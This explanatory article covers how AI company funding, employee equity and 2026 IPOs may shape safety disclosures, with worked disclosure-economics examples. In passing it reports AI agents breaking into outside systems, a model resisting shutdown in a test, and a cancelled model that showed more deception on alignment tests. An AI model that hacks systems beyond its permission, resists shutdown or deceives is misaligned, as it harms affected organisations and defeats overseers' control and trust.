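# Financial incentives and safety disclosures at frontier AI companies before a public listing

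## How AI companies raise money, pay staff in shares and go public

Frontier AI companies develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best known are OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (the maker of Claude), Google DeepMind, and xAI, which merged with Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX in February 2026. Google DeepMind belongs to a company that has traded on the stock exchange for two decades. The others grew as private companies, funded by a fairly small group of investors, and the public could not buy their shares. A private company goes public through an initial public offering (IPO), or listing, which is its first sale of shares to the public. The shares then trade on an exchange. SpaceX held its IPO in June 2026 and Anthropic held one in November. OpenAI now aims to hold one in the first half of 2027.

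Safety disclosures are anything an AI company or its staff tells outsiders about the risks of its AI, from technical reports on new models to resignation letters. Many of the people who write them own shares in the company or have been promised some, and a public listing largely determines when they can sell those shares and for how much. Observers disagree about whether this changes what these people say about risk, and the disagreement is hard to follow without knowing roughly how the shares work.

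### How investors price a private company

The companies need so much capital mainly to pay for computing. Anthropic's long-term purchase commitments and leases, mostly for computing, total $900.9 billion, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*. Companies can raise money well before they spend it. By 30 June 2026 Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion and still held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called this the most striking new fact about the company.

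In a private funding round, the company and its new investors agree on a price per share, and the company issues new shares at that price. The "pre-money" valuation is the price multiplied by the number of shares that existed before the round, and the "post-money" valuation adds the new cash. According to Verdict's *OpenAI closes $122bn funding round at $852bn valuation*, OpenAI's March 2026 round added $122 billion to a pre-money valuation of $730 billion, for a post-money valuation of $852 billion. The new investors got about a seventh of the company.

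The $852 billion valuation comes from applying the price paid by the buyers of a seventh of the company to every share. Founders, staff and earlier investors therefore all gain when the share price rises. Suppose an engineer holds 10,000 shares, an early fund 5 million and a founder 10 million, and the price rises from $30 in one round to $90 in the next. The engineer's stake goes from $300,000 to $900,000, the fund's from $150 million to $450 million, and the founder's from $300 million to $900 million, although none of them has sold anything. The new shares dilute them, so each owns a smaller percentage of the company, but their holdings are still worth three times as much. These gains are paper wealth, and a lower price in the next round would reduce the value of all three holdings by the same proportion.

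The headline number should be discounted somewhat. Private investors usually buy preferred shares, which give them first claim on the proceeds of a sale or liquidation, while employees mostly hold common shares without that protection. Some of the money may also be conditional. Amazon pledged $50 billion in OpenAI's March round, but $35 billion of that depends on OpenAI either going public or reaching artificial general intelligence (loosely, AI that matches people at most intellectual work), according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI valued at $1 trillion after record $157 billion funding round*.

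Even so, valuations have risen steeply. OpenAI was valued at $300 billion in March 2025, according to NBC Los Angeles' *OpenAI closes $40 billion funding round, largest private tech deal on record*, and at nearly three times that a year later. Anthropic (2025) announced a valuation of $183 billion in September 2025, and by May 2026 the company was valued at $965 billion, after a $65 billion round. Some reports give $900 billion for May, which excludes the new money. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that SpaceX's valuation rose from $800 billion in 2025 to $1.25 trillion after its merger with xAI.

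### One share, from grant to sale

A restricted stock unit (RSU) is a promise to give an employee one share once they meet stated conditions. The usual condition is staying at the company for a set time, and earning the units this way is called vesting. A common schedule lasts four years with a one-year "cliff", the first date on which any units vest. Suppose an engineer joins a private AI company with a grant of 4,800 RSUs on this schedule. On the first anniversary 1,200 units vest, and after that 100 vest every month. If the engineer leaves after eleven months, none vest.

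Employees of private companies often have to meet a second condition, besides staying, before they receive their shares. For most of Anthropic's RSUs, that condition was tied to the company's listing, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO Puts $26.8 Billion In Unrecognised Employee Stock Costs In Focus*. On such terms our engineer, two years in, would have met the service condition on 2,400 units but would still own no shares. Had Anthropic listed on 30 June 2026, it would have booked $2.9 billion of RSU expense that day for work its staff had already done. Its total unrecognised RSU expense was $23.7 billion, most of it for work they had not yet done.

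People who join early tend to hold options instead. An option is the right to buy a share at a fixed "exercise" price, so it gains value as the share price rises above that level. The average exercise price of Anthropic's outstanding options was $2.89, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires*. At the eventual offer price of $83, that means an average gain of about $80 per option before tax. At the end of June, based on a lower estimated share price, the paper gain on all these options was $98.2 billion, about half of it on options that had already vested.

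Vested shares in a private company are also hard to turn into cash. Axios' *Anthropic raises alarm over secondary share sales* (2026) describes a May 2026 warning from Anthropic that any sale of its stock without its board's approval was void. The warning named eight trading platforms. Most startups have similar rules. The main approved way to sell is a tender offer, an organised sale of some staff shares to the company or to investors. Anthropic completed one in April 2026, covering about 180 million shares at $25.91 each, or $4.66 billion. Those who sold received less than a third of the November offer price.

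The listing meets the second condition on the engineer's RSUs, so the 2,400 units become 2,400 shares, less whatever the company withholds for tax. A lock-up agreement then bars existing shareholders from selling for a set time after the listing. This is meant to stop insiders from flooding the market in the first weeks, as Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry* explains. A lock-up usually lasts 180 days, according to The Standard's *Anthropic plans to publicly unveil IPO prospectus after Labor Day*, though Anthropic chose a staged release that let eligible staff sell up to a tenth of their holdings on the first day.

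Even after that, the engineer may not be free to sell at any time. Many insiders use a 10b5-1 plan, which sets out in writing when and how they will sell, to guard against accusations of trading on inside knowledge. At least 30 days must pass between making the plan and selling, and Anthropic is extending that to 60 for many employees, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday*. Several years can therefore pass between grant and sale, during which the value of the engineer's largest asset depends on what other people think of the company.

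Mint's *Anthropic IPO raises $81 billion at $1.75 trillion valuation* cites an estimate by the research firm Sacra that about 2,800 Anthropic employees could hold at least $1 million each in vested equity before tax. That would be roughly half the company's workforce, which was about 5,300 at the end of September. A share marketplace estimated that 598 hold $100 million or more. Anthropic's filing does not break down individual holdings, so both figures are best read as guesses. More is known about the founders. Reuters estimated their seven stakes at close to $20 billion each, and each founder sold about $280 million of shares in the offering, at $83 a share.

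### From confidential draft to first trade

A company that wants to list in the United States first sends a draft registration statement, Form S-1, to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of securities markets. It can do this confidentially, which lets it deal with the SEC's comments before rivals and reporters see its accounts. Filing a draft commits the company to little. When Anthropic (2026) announced its draft on 1 June, it said only that it now had the option to go public, and gave no price or number of shares. OpenAI was vaguer about its own filing, saying "it may be a while" in a statement that The Straits Times' *ChatGPT owner OpenAI may delay IPO until 2027 on tech stock volatility* dates to 9 June.

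The company then files the S-1 publicly. Most of it is the prospectus, the document for investors, which sets out the company's accounts, its business and the "risk factors" that could harm the company or its shareholders. The version that Anthropic filed on 26 October still left the price range blank. The SEC reviews the prospectus, but the cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries a standard notice that the SEC has not approved the shares or judged whether the prospectus is accurate.

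During the quiet period around these months, securities law limits what the company may say in public, so that buyers rely on the prospectus rather than promotion. This matters for safety disclosures because an essay or interview about the power of the company's models could also look like promotion.

Executives and their bankers then go on a roadshow, presenting the company to large investors and collecting orders, which influence the price. Anthropic and its founders marketed 825 million shares at $70 to $78. Mascarenhas and Lipschultz report in *Anthropic IPO raises $107.3 billion, surpassing SpaceX's record debut* that demand came to nearly seven times the shares on offer. The sellers raised the offering to 980 million shares at $83. The SEC declared the registration effective the same day, 18 November, and trading began the next morning.

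News reports give several totals for what Anthropic raised because they count different share sales. The basic offering came to $81.3 billion. The underwriters, the banks that sold the shares, then used their option to buy 147 million more shares, which brought the total to $93.5 billion. Anthropic also sold $26.0 billion of non-voting shares at the same price directly to seven companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. This brought the total to $119.5 billion, as Anthropic (2026) reported at the closing, of which about $2 billion went to existing shareholders who sold shares.

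A company's valuation depends partly on which shares are counted. At its first-day closing price, Anthropic was worth about $1.27 trillion on the shares then outstanding and about $1.75 trillion "fully diluted", according to The National's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price after volatile Nasdaq debut* (2026). The fully diluted figure also counts shares the company has promised but not yet issued, for instance through options and RSUs.

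SpaceX had gone through the same steps in the spring. It sold $75 billion of shares at a valuation of $1.75 trillion (*Anthropic opens books on AI's explosive growth and staggering costs*, 2026), and the price rose 19% on the first day of trading (Business Today, *Anthropic IPO*).

| Date (2026) | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 31 March | OpenAI announces a $122 billion private round at $852 billion | The Straits Times |
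| 1 June | Anthropic submits its confidential draft S-1 | Anthropic |
| By 9 June (8 June in some accounts) | OpenAI announces its own confidential filing | The Straits Times |
| 12 June | SpaceX, owner of xAI, begins trading after selling shares at $135; it raises $75 billion, later $85.7 billion with the underwriters' option | Business Today; Mint |
| 26 October | Anthropic files its public S-1 | Anthropic |
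| 6 November | OpenAI receives about $11 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion | See below |
| 18 November | Anthropic prices its shares at $83, raising $81.3 billion at about $1.5 trillion fully diluted | Mascarenhas and Lipschultz |
| 19 November | Anthropic's shares open at $111.50 and close at $97.17 | The National |
| 20 November | Anthropic's offering closes, at $119.5 billion with the private sale | Anthropic |
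| 1 December | OpenAI's round is still open; it plans to list in the first half of 2027 | See below |

OpenAI has raised money from some investors at a valuation of $1.25 trillion in its autumn round, but reports conflict on whether the round has closed. The company had set out in September to raise $30 billion at $1.4 trillion or more. Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026), relaying Bloomberg, described $11 billion as the first part of a round of up to $20 billion. A few days later, Interfax-Ukraine's *OpenAI провела інвестраунд на $15 млрд, отримавши оцінку в $1,25 трлн*, relaying CNBC, reported a completed round of $15 billion. The most recent accounts indicate that the round is still open. On 1 December, Exame's *OpenAI enfrenta resistência para captar US$ 20 bilhões* (2026), drawing on the Financial Times, said that OpenAI had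 given investors more time and had not finished raising the money. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) said the same.

### Who writes safety disclosures, and for whom

The prospectus is only one of the places where these companies describe the dangers of their technology, and it has unusual authors and readers.

| Kind of disclosure | Who writes it | Who mainly reads it |
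|---|---|---|
| Safety framework: the company's rules for testing and safeguarding more capable models | Policy and safety staff, with the leadership's approval | Governments, researchers, the company's own staff |
| System card: a report on a new model's abilities, test results and safeguards | The teams that built and tested the model | Researchers, business customers, reporters |
| Risk report: an assessment of how much harm the company's models could do, given its safeguards | Safety researchers | Outside evaluators, regulators |
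| Incident report: an account of something that went wrong | Safety and security staff, often with lawyers | Regulators, the people affected, the press |
| Prospectus, especially its risk factors | Executives and lawyers, with the underwriters' review | Investors and the SEC |
| Executives' essays, speeches and interviews | The executive, often with communications staff | The public, politicians, investors |
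| Personal statements by current or former staff | The individual | Colleagues, reporters, the public |

Almost everything in the table passes through people who hold the company's shares. The last row is a partial exception because a person speaking alone needs nobody's approval, but a departing employee may still own stock and may have signed a non-disparagement agreement, a promise not to criticise the company.

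Safety researchers and investors can read the same fact differently. If a model resists being shut down in a test, a safety researcher wants to know how the test worked and how often the model resisted. An investor wants to know whether the result is "material", meaning important enough for a reasonable investor to consider before buying or selling. Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* advised readers to look in the S-1 for safety incidents and testing. It also treated safety work as a possible business cost, advising readers to look for any sign that stronger safeguards could slow product releases.

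Anthropic's disclosures about risk range in tone from legal warning to plea. Its S-1 lists 88 risk factors over 93 pages. In the first, the company says that its models have behaved in "unintended, misaligned, or autonomous ways", where "misaligned" means at odds with what their developers intended. Six weeks before that filing, Dario Amodei, the chief executive, published an essay urging the whole industry to slow down. An extra year or two, he wrote, could "greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong" (quoted in Moran, 2026, *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*). Someone who read only the essay would get a rather different idea of what the company believes from someone who read only the risk factor.

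### Four views of what the money does

One view is that financial incentives lead companies and their staff to say less about risk than they know, because bad news lowers the value of shares that nearly everyone inside depends on. A second view is that warnings of catastrophe help companies attract investors, because a technology that could end civilisation sounds like one worth trillions. A third is that going public makes companies more candid, because securities law penalises leaving material facts out of a prospectus. A fourth is that the right governance can keep safety decisions out of investors' hands. The main example is Anthropic, a public benefit corporation, which means its directors must balance shareholders' interests with a stated public purpose. Some of those directors are elected by its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company.

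The first two views disagree about whether talk of danger lowers or raises a company's valuation. The answer may depend on the danger. Talk of a distant catastrophe could make the product seem more impressive, while news of a recent customer data leak would not. A company could then overstate the first and play down the second, and both views would be partly right. The third view depends on whether companies fear lawsuits more than they want a high valuation, and whether that fear leads them to disclose information or just longer lists of warnings. The fourth depends on who makes the final decision when a safety measure would cost a great deal of money, and whether those people own shares.

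## The case that money makes companies say less about risk

Many people who hold this view have worked at the companies. In 2024 a group of current and former staff published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. William Saunders, who had spent three years on OpenAI's technical staff, signed the letter and reproduced it for the US Senate in *Written Testimony of William Saunders* (2024). The signatories wrote that AI companies have "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight". They said the companies knew far more than outsiders about what their models could do and how well their safeguards worked, but had only weak obligations to share that information, and that not all companies could be relied on to share it voluntarily.

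Helen Toner, a former OpenAI director, spoke at the same Senate hearing. *Written testimony of Helen Toner* (2024) focuses on the gap between how people talk about AI inside the leading companies and outside them. She also named fundraising as a cause, saying the companies are under enormous pressure to move fast, beat competitors and "raise money from investors" (*Former OpenAI, Meta, Google officials urge Congress to adopt AI safety*).

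Dean Baker, an economist at the Center for Economic and Policy Research, puts it more bluntly in The National Memo's *No Brakes! Anthropic Speeding Toward IPO As The World Awaits AI Disaster*. He thinks the public knows of only a small fraction of the dangerous situations that have already arisen, because company leaders would conceal a troubling incident if they could. He offers little evidence for this. His closest example is Nvidia's $12.9 billion purchase of Hugging Face, an AI company that OpenAI's agents had hacked in July 2026. Baker suggests the purchase may have prevented a lawsuit that would have exposed OpenAI's safety practices, but he concedes that Nvidia had long-standing links with Hugging Face and may just have wanted to own it.

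Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School said in NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) that if a listed company makes a safety decision that hurts profits, its stock will react and investors will have reasons to push back. He was talking about decisions such as delaying a model, but a company that fears that reaction also has a reason to keep quiet about the risks that would justify a delay. NPR put the combined holdings of Anthropic's employees at an estimated $232 billion. On the day of the listing, Amodei promised to take "as long as is necessary" over each system and not to bend to business pressure.

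Companies can say less about risk without anyone lying. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, describes in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026) how he played down his colleagues' warnings for years, believing what he needed to believe to keep doing work he loved. He adds that the heads of AI companies also face constraints from shareholders and profit incentives.

Joe Benton, who left Anthropic's safety team in August 2026 for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI risks, puts more weight on competition. Benton (2026) wrote in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* that competition pushes every frontier company to underinvest in safety, and that a company could lose control of its systems "without the public ever knowing". Competition and fundraising are hard to separate, since a company that falls behind will also struggle to raise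 money.

The argument depends on safety problems lowering a company's value, and the evidence for that is mixed. In September 2026, after the hacks and Amodei's call for the industry to slow down, Hindustan Times' *Should Anthropic press pause on a potential $2trn IPO?* reported speculation that Anthropic's underwriters might cut its valuation or postpone the listing. The venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya said investors would demand a substantial discount if the companies' safety claims were true, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic eyes IPO despite AI safety warnings*. Yet two months later Anthropic sold its shares above the marketed range. Stan's *OpenAI and Anthropic warn of AI risks while racing to IPO* (2026) points out that both companies had called for a global slowdown in the same fortnight in June that they filed for IPOs. General alarm about AI evidently did not deter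 enough buyers to matter. The argument is stronger for a specific problem that would lower what buyers expect the company to earn, such as a model it cannot safely sell.

### Four ways of saying less

The simplest way for a company to say less about risk is to keep a known problem from outsiders. Outsiders seldom catch a company doing this, and the most relevant recent dispute is unresolved. Around the start of October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, two of whom had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face hack. One of them, Mikita Balesni, says the company told him he had been speaking too much to third-party safety organisations, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). OpenAI says that the three mishandled sensitive information and that it remains committed to outside evaluators. It had let METR and another research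 organisation examine internal records of the hack, which is hard to reconcile with simple concealment.

A company can also avoid finding risks in the first place. Saunders told the Senate that OpenAI had pioneered parts of the testing for dangerous capabilities but had "repeatedly prioritized deployment over rigor", and that it might therefore miss such capabilities in future. David Robinson, who led the writing of safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, resigned in autumn 2026 with a similar complaint. He wrote that the sprint from launch to launch leaves too little room for care, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*. OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down, as Voice of Sikkim's *David Robinson OpenAI Resignation* reports. Robinson blames the company's culture, though, and haste would leave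 the same gaps at a company under no pressure from investors.

A company can disclose a risk in mild wording that makes it seem less serious. Mowshowitz complained that Anthropic's S-1 mentions existential risk only briefly and treats misaligned models mostly as an ordinary technical matter. He thinks the company played down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety in order to sound like a normal business. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* instead presents the same document as a list of extraordinary dangers. Tone is hard to judge without a baseline, and Mowshowitz could compare the filing with years of Anthropic's other writing.

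Finally, a company can delay disclosing a risk until it has raised the money. *Another Anthropic researcher warns of AI race risks after quitting* (Rai, 2026) recounts that AI agents broke into outside systems in January and May 2026, and that the public learned of both cases only in September. Anthropic closed a funding round in May, after the January case but before the public knew about it. Although the timing looks bad, Anthropic seems to have been slow to look for such cases rather than slow to disclose them, since it reported the January case itself and then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. Researchers disclosed the May case, which involved OpenAI's agents, but their disclosure doesn't establish when OpenAI learned of it.

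The quiet period also gives companies a respectable reason to delay talking about risk. The rules are intentionally vague, according to *Voluntary Disclosure and Information Asymmetry*, and lawyers think the period runs from when a company first contemplates an offering until the offering is complete. A cautious lawyer could advise silence on almost anything during those months. Baker suspects that Anthropic hurried its listing to finish before a disaster, which is slightly different from holding back news of one.

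### When silence pays

Economists have studied this problem since the early 1980s, usually by looking at how companies disclose earnings. In separate 1981 papers, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed why a seller should not benefit from staying silent. Suppose buyers know that every seller has tested its product, and that sellers can publish their results truthfully at no cost. The sellers with the best results publish them. Buyers then think less of the silent sellers, because the best are no longer among them. The sellers with the next-best results now do better by publishing too, and this repeats until only the seller with the worst result has no reason to publish. Economists call this "unravelling", and Dye (2015), in *Optimal Disclosure Decisions When There are Penalties for Nondisclosure*, credits it with founding the literature on voluntary disclosure.

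Real companies keep plenty of secrets, so later researchers asked which of these assumptions fails. In 1983, Robert Verrecchia proposed that disclosure has a cost. Ronald Dye's *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985) proposed that buyers often cannot tell whether a seller has any information to hide. Smith's *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8* presents these as the two standard explanations for silence.

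In a simple example of Dye's explanation, a firm is worth 100 if its product has no safety problem and 60 if it has one. The chance of a problem is 30%, and the chance that the firm has tested for one is 50%. Investors know these odds but cannot tell whether the firm has tested.

Imagine 1,000 such firms. Of the 500 that have tested, 350 found nothing wrong. They publish the result, and investors value them at 100. The other 150 found a problem and say nothing. The 500 firms that have not tested are silent too, because they have nothing to report, and 150 of them have a problem they do not know about. Investors therefore face 650 silent firms, of which 350 are sound and 300 are not:

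(350 × 100 + 300 × 60) ÷ 650 ≈ 81.5

That is what investors will pay for a silent firm. A firm that knows it has a problem would be worth 60 if it said so, and it gains 21.5 by hiding among firms that simply have not looked. The gain shrinks as investors become surer that firms have tested:

| Chance that a firm has tested | Value of a silent firm | Gain from hiding a problem |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 87.1 | 27.1 |
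| 50% | 81.5 | 21.5 |
| 90% | 67.6 | 7.6 |
| 100% | 60 | 0 |

In the last row every firm has tested, so silence can only mean a problem, and Grossman and Milgrom's result holds again. Dye's later *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures* similarly finds, in a richer model, that a firm withholds less when investors are more likely to know whether it has information.

Frontier AI companies are probably in different rows of this table for different dangers. They benefit more from silence about unfamiliar dangers, where nobody expects a result yet. Everyone knows that they test a major new model before release, so a system card with no results on biological weapons, for example, would attract immediate attention. But few outsiders would have known in the spring of 2026 whether a company had searched old transcripts for break-ins.

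Verrecchia's explanation works even if every firm has tested. Suppose a sound firm can prove its soundness only by revealing methods that rivals will copy, at a cost of 15. Dye's *Proprietary and Nonproprietary Disclosures* calls such information "proprietary", meaning that disclosing it reduces the firm's future cash flows. If all firms stay silent, investors value each at the average of 88. A sound firm that published would end up with only 85, so it stays silent, and a firm with a problem gains 28 by doing the same. But this outcome depends on what investors expect. If they came to expect sound firms to publish, they would value silent firms at 60, and sound firms would rather pay the 15. An industry with the same costs could therefore settle into either silence or disclosure, which is one reason to care whether detailed safety reports remain customary.

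### What a penalty changes

Suppose that hidden problems sometimes come to light and the firm then pays a fixed fine. The firm weighs the expected penalty, which is the fine multiplied by the chance of discovery. In the 50% case, the firm still gains by hiding problems if the expected penalty is below 21.5.

An expected penalty above 21.5 makes some firms with problems disclose them, but it has to exceed 28 to make all of them disclose. As more of these firms disclose, the average silent firm is healthier, so investors pay more for it. With an expected penalty of 25, 90 of the 150 firms disclose and 60 still hide their problems, because a silent firm is then valued at 85, exactly 25 more than one that discloses. Once all 150 disclose, investors assume that a silent firm has not tested and value it at 88, which is 28 more than a firm that discloses. If one concealment in four comes to light,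 the fine has to exceed 112, more than a sound firm is worth, to make all 150 disclose.

Courts often tie damages to the buyers' loss instead. Dye's 2015 paper models that case, with a seller who is caught hiding information paying some multiple of what buyers overpaid. If that multiple times the chance of discovery is less than one, the seller expects to pay back less than it gained by hiding the information, so it hides whenever it would have done so without damages. If one concealment in four is discovered, even damages of three times the overpayment would leave the seller ahead on average. Dye notes that investors in securities lawsuits typically recover far less than they lost.

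He also finds that larger damages can lead to less disclosure, because buyers who expect compensation pay more for silent firms. If buyers in the example expected to recover half of any overpayment on average, they would pay about 84.3 for a silent firm rather than 81.5.

Penalties also affect whether firms test at all. With no penalty, an untested firm in the 50% case is worth 81.5. Testing raises its expected value to about 94.5, because it has a 70% chance of publishing a clean result and being worth 100, and a 30% chance of hiding a bad one and still being worth 81.5. With a penalty large enough to force disclosure, an untested firm is worth 88, and a firm that tests can expect the same (70% of 100 plus 30% of 60). Any cost or delay from testing then makes not testing the better choice. A rule that punishes companies for hiding bad results, but not for failing to look for them, may therefore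 lead them to look less. The arithmetic leaves out the best reason to test, which is that a company can fix what it finds before anyone gets hurt.

### What companies do before they sell shares

Too few frontier AI companies have sold shares to the public for a statistical study of their safety disclosures. The nearest evidence is about other kinds of companies, and it does not show that those companies say less about risk.

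Lang and Lundholm (2000), in *Voluntary Disclosure and Equity Offerings*, compared listed companies that were about to sell new shares (a "seasoned" offering) with similar companies that were not. The issuers sharply increased their disclosures from six months before the offering, especially in the categories where they had most discretion. The increase tended to be largest when existing shareholders were selling too. Forward-looking statements did not increase, probably because securities law discourages them before an offering. Beyer and Guttman write that companies in general tend to disclose more and better information before they sell equity.

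Companies that had kept their disclosures steady lost only a little value when they announced the offering, while those that had greatly increased theirs lost much more, and their shares went on doing badly. Lang and Lundholm suspect that this second group had hyped their stock and so raised money more cheaply. On this evidence, money makes companies selective about what they say and how they say it, though they may well say more than usual. They seem less forthcoming with bad news. Swedroe's *Equity Offerings & Tail Risk* (2016) reviews research on managers who hoard it, for instance to protect their pay or chances of promotion, and warns that buyers of new shares can suffer as a result.

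The best-known study of IPOs, *Earnings Management and the Long-Run Market Performance of Initial Public Offerings* (Teoh, Welch and Wong, 1998), examined accruals, the adjustments that make reported earnings differ from cash received. For example, a company that ships goods in December can book the sale before the customer pays. Such adjustments are normal but leave room for judgement. The study estimated the accruals that each company's industry and sales growth would justify, and treated the rest as the managers' choice. It then sorted the companies into four groups of about 412, from the most conservative to the most aggressive. Over three years, shares in the most aggressive group returned about 20% less than those in the most conservative, and between 15% and 30% less under other methods of calculation. A companion study, *Are Accruals during Initial Public Offerings Opportunistic?*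 (Teoh, Wong and Rao, 1998), found that the average IPO company reports unusually high earnings in the year it lists and poor earnings later.

Only six of 485 such companies that listed between 1980 and 1985 appear among 159 known violators of SEC reporting rules. Teoh, Welch and Wong say their results are consistent with managers exploiting gullible investors but do not prove that anyone did so on purpose. The pattern also does not hold everywhere. *Earnings management in Malaysian IPOs* finds that aggressive accounting predicted poor returns only during the East Asian financial crisis, and that owners who wanted to keep control of their companies were willing to forgo aggressive accounting.

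Managers find ways to slant a company's accounts in its favor, even though auditors check them against detailed rules. Safety reports leave much more to the company's discretion, so one would expect at least as much slanting there. On the other hand, earnings directly affect what investors will pay, while few investors would know how to price a model's score on a test for deception. The companies in the 1998 study also had almost no press coverage before they listed, and the largest size group started at $100 million. A company worth over a trillion dollars has reporters, rivals, outside evaluators and former employees looking for what it left out. The studies are decent evidence that companies about to sell shares present themselves as favorably as they can, but they are little evidence of whether a frontier AI company would conceal a serious incident.

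### If the problem comes out anyway

The main objection is that hiding an incident would be bad business. Serious incidents tend to become public, and a company that has hidden one loses its customers' and regulators' trust on top of any losses from the incident itself. The January and May break-ins became public within the year. But nobody can count the incidents that stay hidden, so the chance of discovery is unknown.

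In the worked example, the objection holds for only some shareholders. Suppose the firm that knows it has a problem, and is really worth 60, sells new shares for 7. That is roughly 8% of the company, close to the fraction of Anthropic that the November offering and private sale covered. If investors value the firm at 81.5, they accept fewer shares for their 7 than they should. The old shareholders gain only slightly, because they still own most of a company with a problem. Their stake is really worth about 61.7 instead of 60. If half of all hidden problems come out, and the concealment then costs the company another 4 in lost customers or lawsuits, the old shareholders would have done better to be honest.

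An employee or early investor who sells everything at the higher price gets 81.5 for something worth 60, over a third more than an honest price, and bears none of the later loss. Eligible Anthropic staff can sell at most a tenth of their holding on the first day, which would roughly double the small gain of those who sell nothing but leave the other nine tenths exposed to the loss. The objection is therefore strongest for founders who expect to hold their shares for many years, and weakest for anyone who can sell everything before the news breaks. Ertimur, Sletten and colleagues write that the poor returns that tend to follow IPOs suggest that informed shareholders can benefit from selling to less informed ones at the right moment.

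A company that will need more money later has a further reason to be honest. In the 1998 IPO study, 170 of the conservative companies later sold more shares, compared with 152 of the aggressive ones. The difference is modest, but frontier AI companies raise money far more often than most companies do. Candour can also help in the IPO itself. *Voluntary Disclosure and Informed Trading* notes that disclosure before an IPO puts less informed buyers at less of a disadvantage, even though strategic silence can raise the expected price.

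On 28 September 2026, in the middle of its autumn fundraising, OpenAI cancelled the release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model. According to Voice of Sikkim, its head of safety systems said that the model had done poorly on alignment tests and shown higher levels of deception. The cancellation may help explain why OpenAI then raised money at a lower valuation than it had sought, although the summer's hacks gave investors other reasons to hesitate. The disclosure is a counterexample to the view that companies keep bad safety results to themselves before a financing. However, OpenAI would have gained little from silence, because it had planned a release, everyone knew that it tested its models, and investors would have drawn their own conclusions when the model did not appear.

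## The case that warnings of catastrophe help to sell the company

Other critics think AI companies talk about danger too much because it is profitable. Critics have suspected this since soon after ChatGPT's release. When Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told interviewers that the bad case for AI was "lights out for all of us", Techdirt's *The AI Doomers’ Playbook* (2023) replied that "the paranoia is the marketing".

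By 2026 Altman was making much the same charge against Anthropic. In April Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from general release, saying it was too good at finding security flaws, and gave access to a small group of organisations, including Google, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase. Altman called this incredible marketing. He compared it to telling people you have built a bomb and will sell them a shelter for $100 million, according to HotNews.ro's *Sam Altman compară modelul Mythos cu aruncarea unei bombe*. He acknowledged that some of the safety concerns were legitimate.

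David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar, has made this argument the longest. In May 2025 he said that Anthropic took legitimate concerns and made "the most sensationalist version" of them, and that October he accused it of "regulatory capture", which means bending regulation to a company's benefit. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026) collects these remarks approvingly. Neither man is neutral, since Altman runs Anthropic's main rival and Sacks served an administration that is fighting Anthropic in court.

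### How a warning could bring in money

Saying that a model can do dangerous things implies that it can do difficult things. When Amodei says that AI could wipe out half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years, an employer may conclude that Claude can do a junior analyst's work. Serazio (2026) makes this argument about warnings of extinction in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*. Anthropic has even used the theme in its advertising. *New Anthropic Ad Implies AI Could Kill Us All* (Landymore, 2026) describes a July commercial about asking the "hard questions" of AI.

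The Straits Times' *AI’s doomsday hype highlights the dark art of marketing* gives the older example of GPT-2, which OpenAI said in 2019 was too dangerous to release. OpenAI released the model later, and the main effect was to make people more curious about the company. The column also cites research dating back to the 1940s that found that admitting an argument's weaknesses makes it more persuasive, particularly to educated or sceptical listeners. However, it acknowledges that Anthropic's evidence about Mythos was unsettling. The model had found previously unknown flaws in several operating systems, so the warning about it was at least a fair description of the product.

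Such warnings are stranger when addressed to investors. The historian Margaret O'Mara says in The Straits Times' *Anthropic’s IPO pitch embraces AI’s promise and peril* that dotcom companies could promise "big, safe growth", whereas AI companies call their product both world-changing and dangerous. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) called the possible end of civilisation "a doozy of a risk factor". But investors can mostly leave that risk out of the price because, as Mowshowitz remarks, Anthropic's shares and bonds would perform identically if AI killed everyone.

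Suppose an investor thinks there is a 20% chance that AI transforms the economy, which would make a share worth $300, and an 80% chance that it turns out to be an ordinary technology, which would make the share worth $50. The share is worth $100 on average. The investor then hears a frightening and convincing warning, and now sees a 10% chance of extinction, a 27% chance of transformation and a 63% chance of the ordinary outcome. Cash, bonds and houses are all worthless after extinction too, so it gives no reason to prefer them. Among the futures with anybody left to own things, transformation now has a 30% chance, and the share is worth $125:

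0.30 × $300 + 0.70 × $50 = $125

Even if the investor treats extinction as an ordinary total loss, the share is worth $112.50, still more than before. The whole gain comes from the investor's new belief that AI is more powerful. A warning that raised the chance of extinction without changing the relative odds of the scenarios in which humanity survives would not move the price relative to other assets.

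A disaster that people survive, such as an AI-assisted cyberattack, would lower Anthropic's share price if it left the company facing lawsuits. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon* that the company warns in its S-1 that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic incident. The company therefore has a much stronger financial incentive to talk about extinction than about liability.

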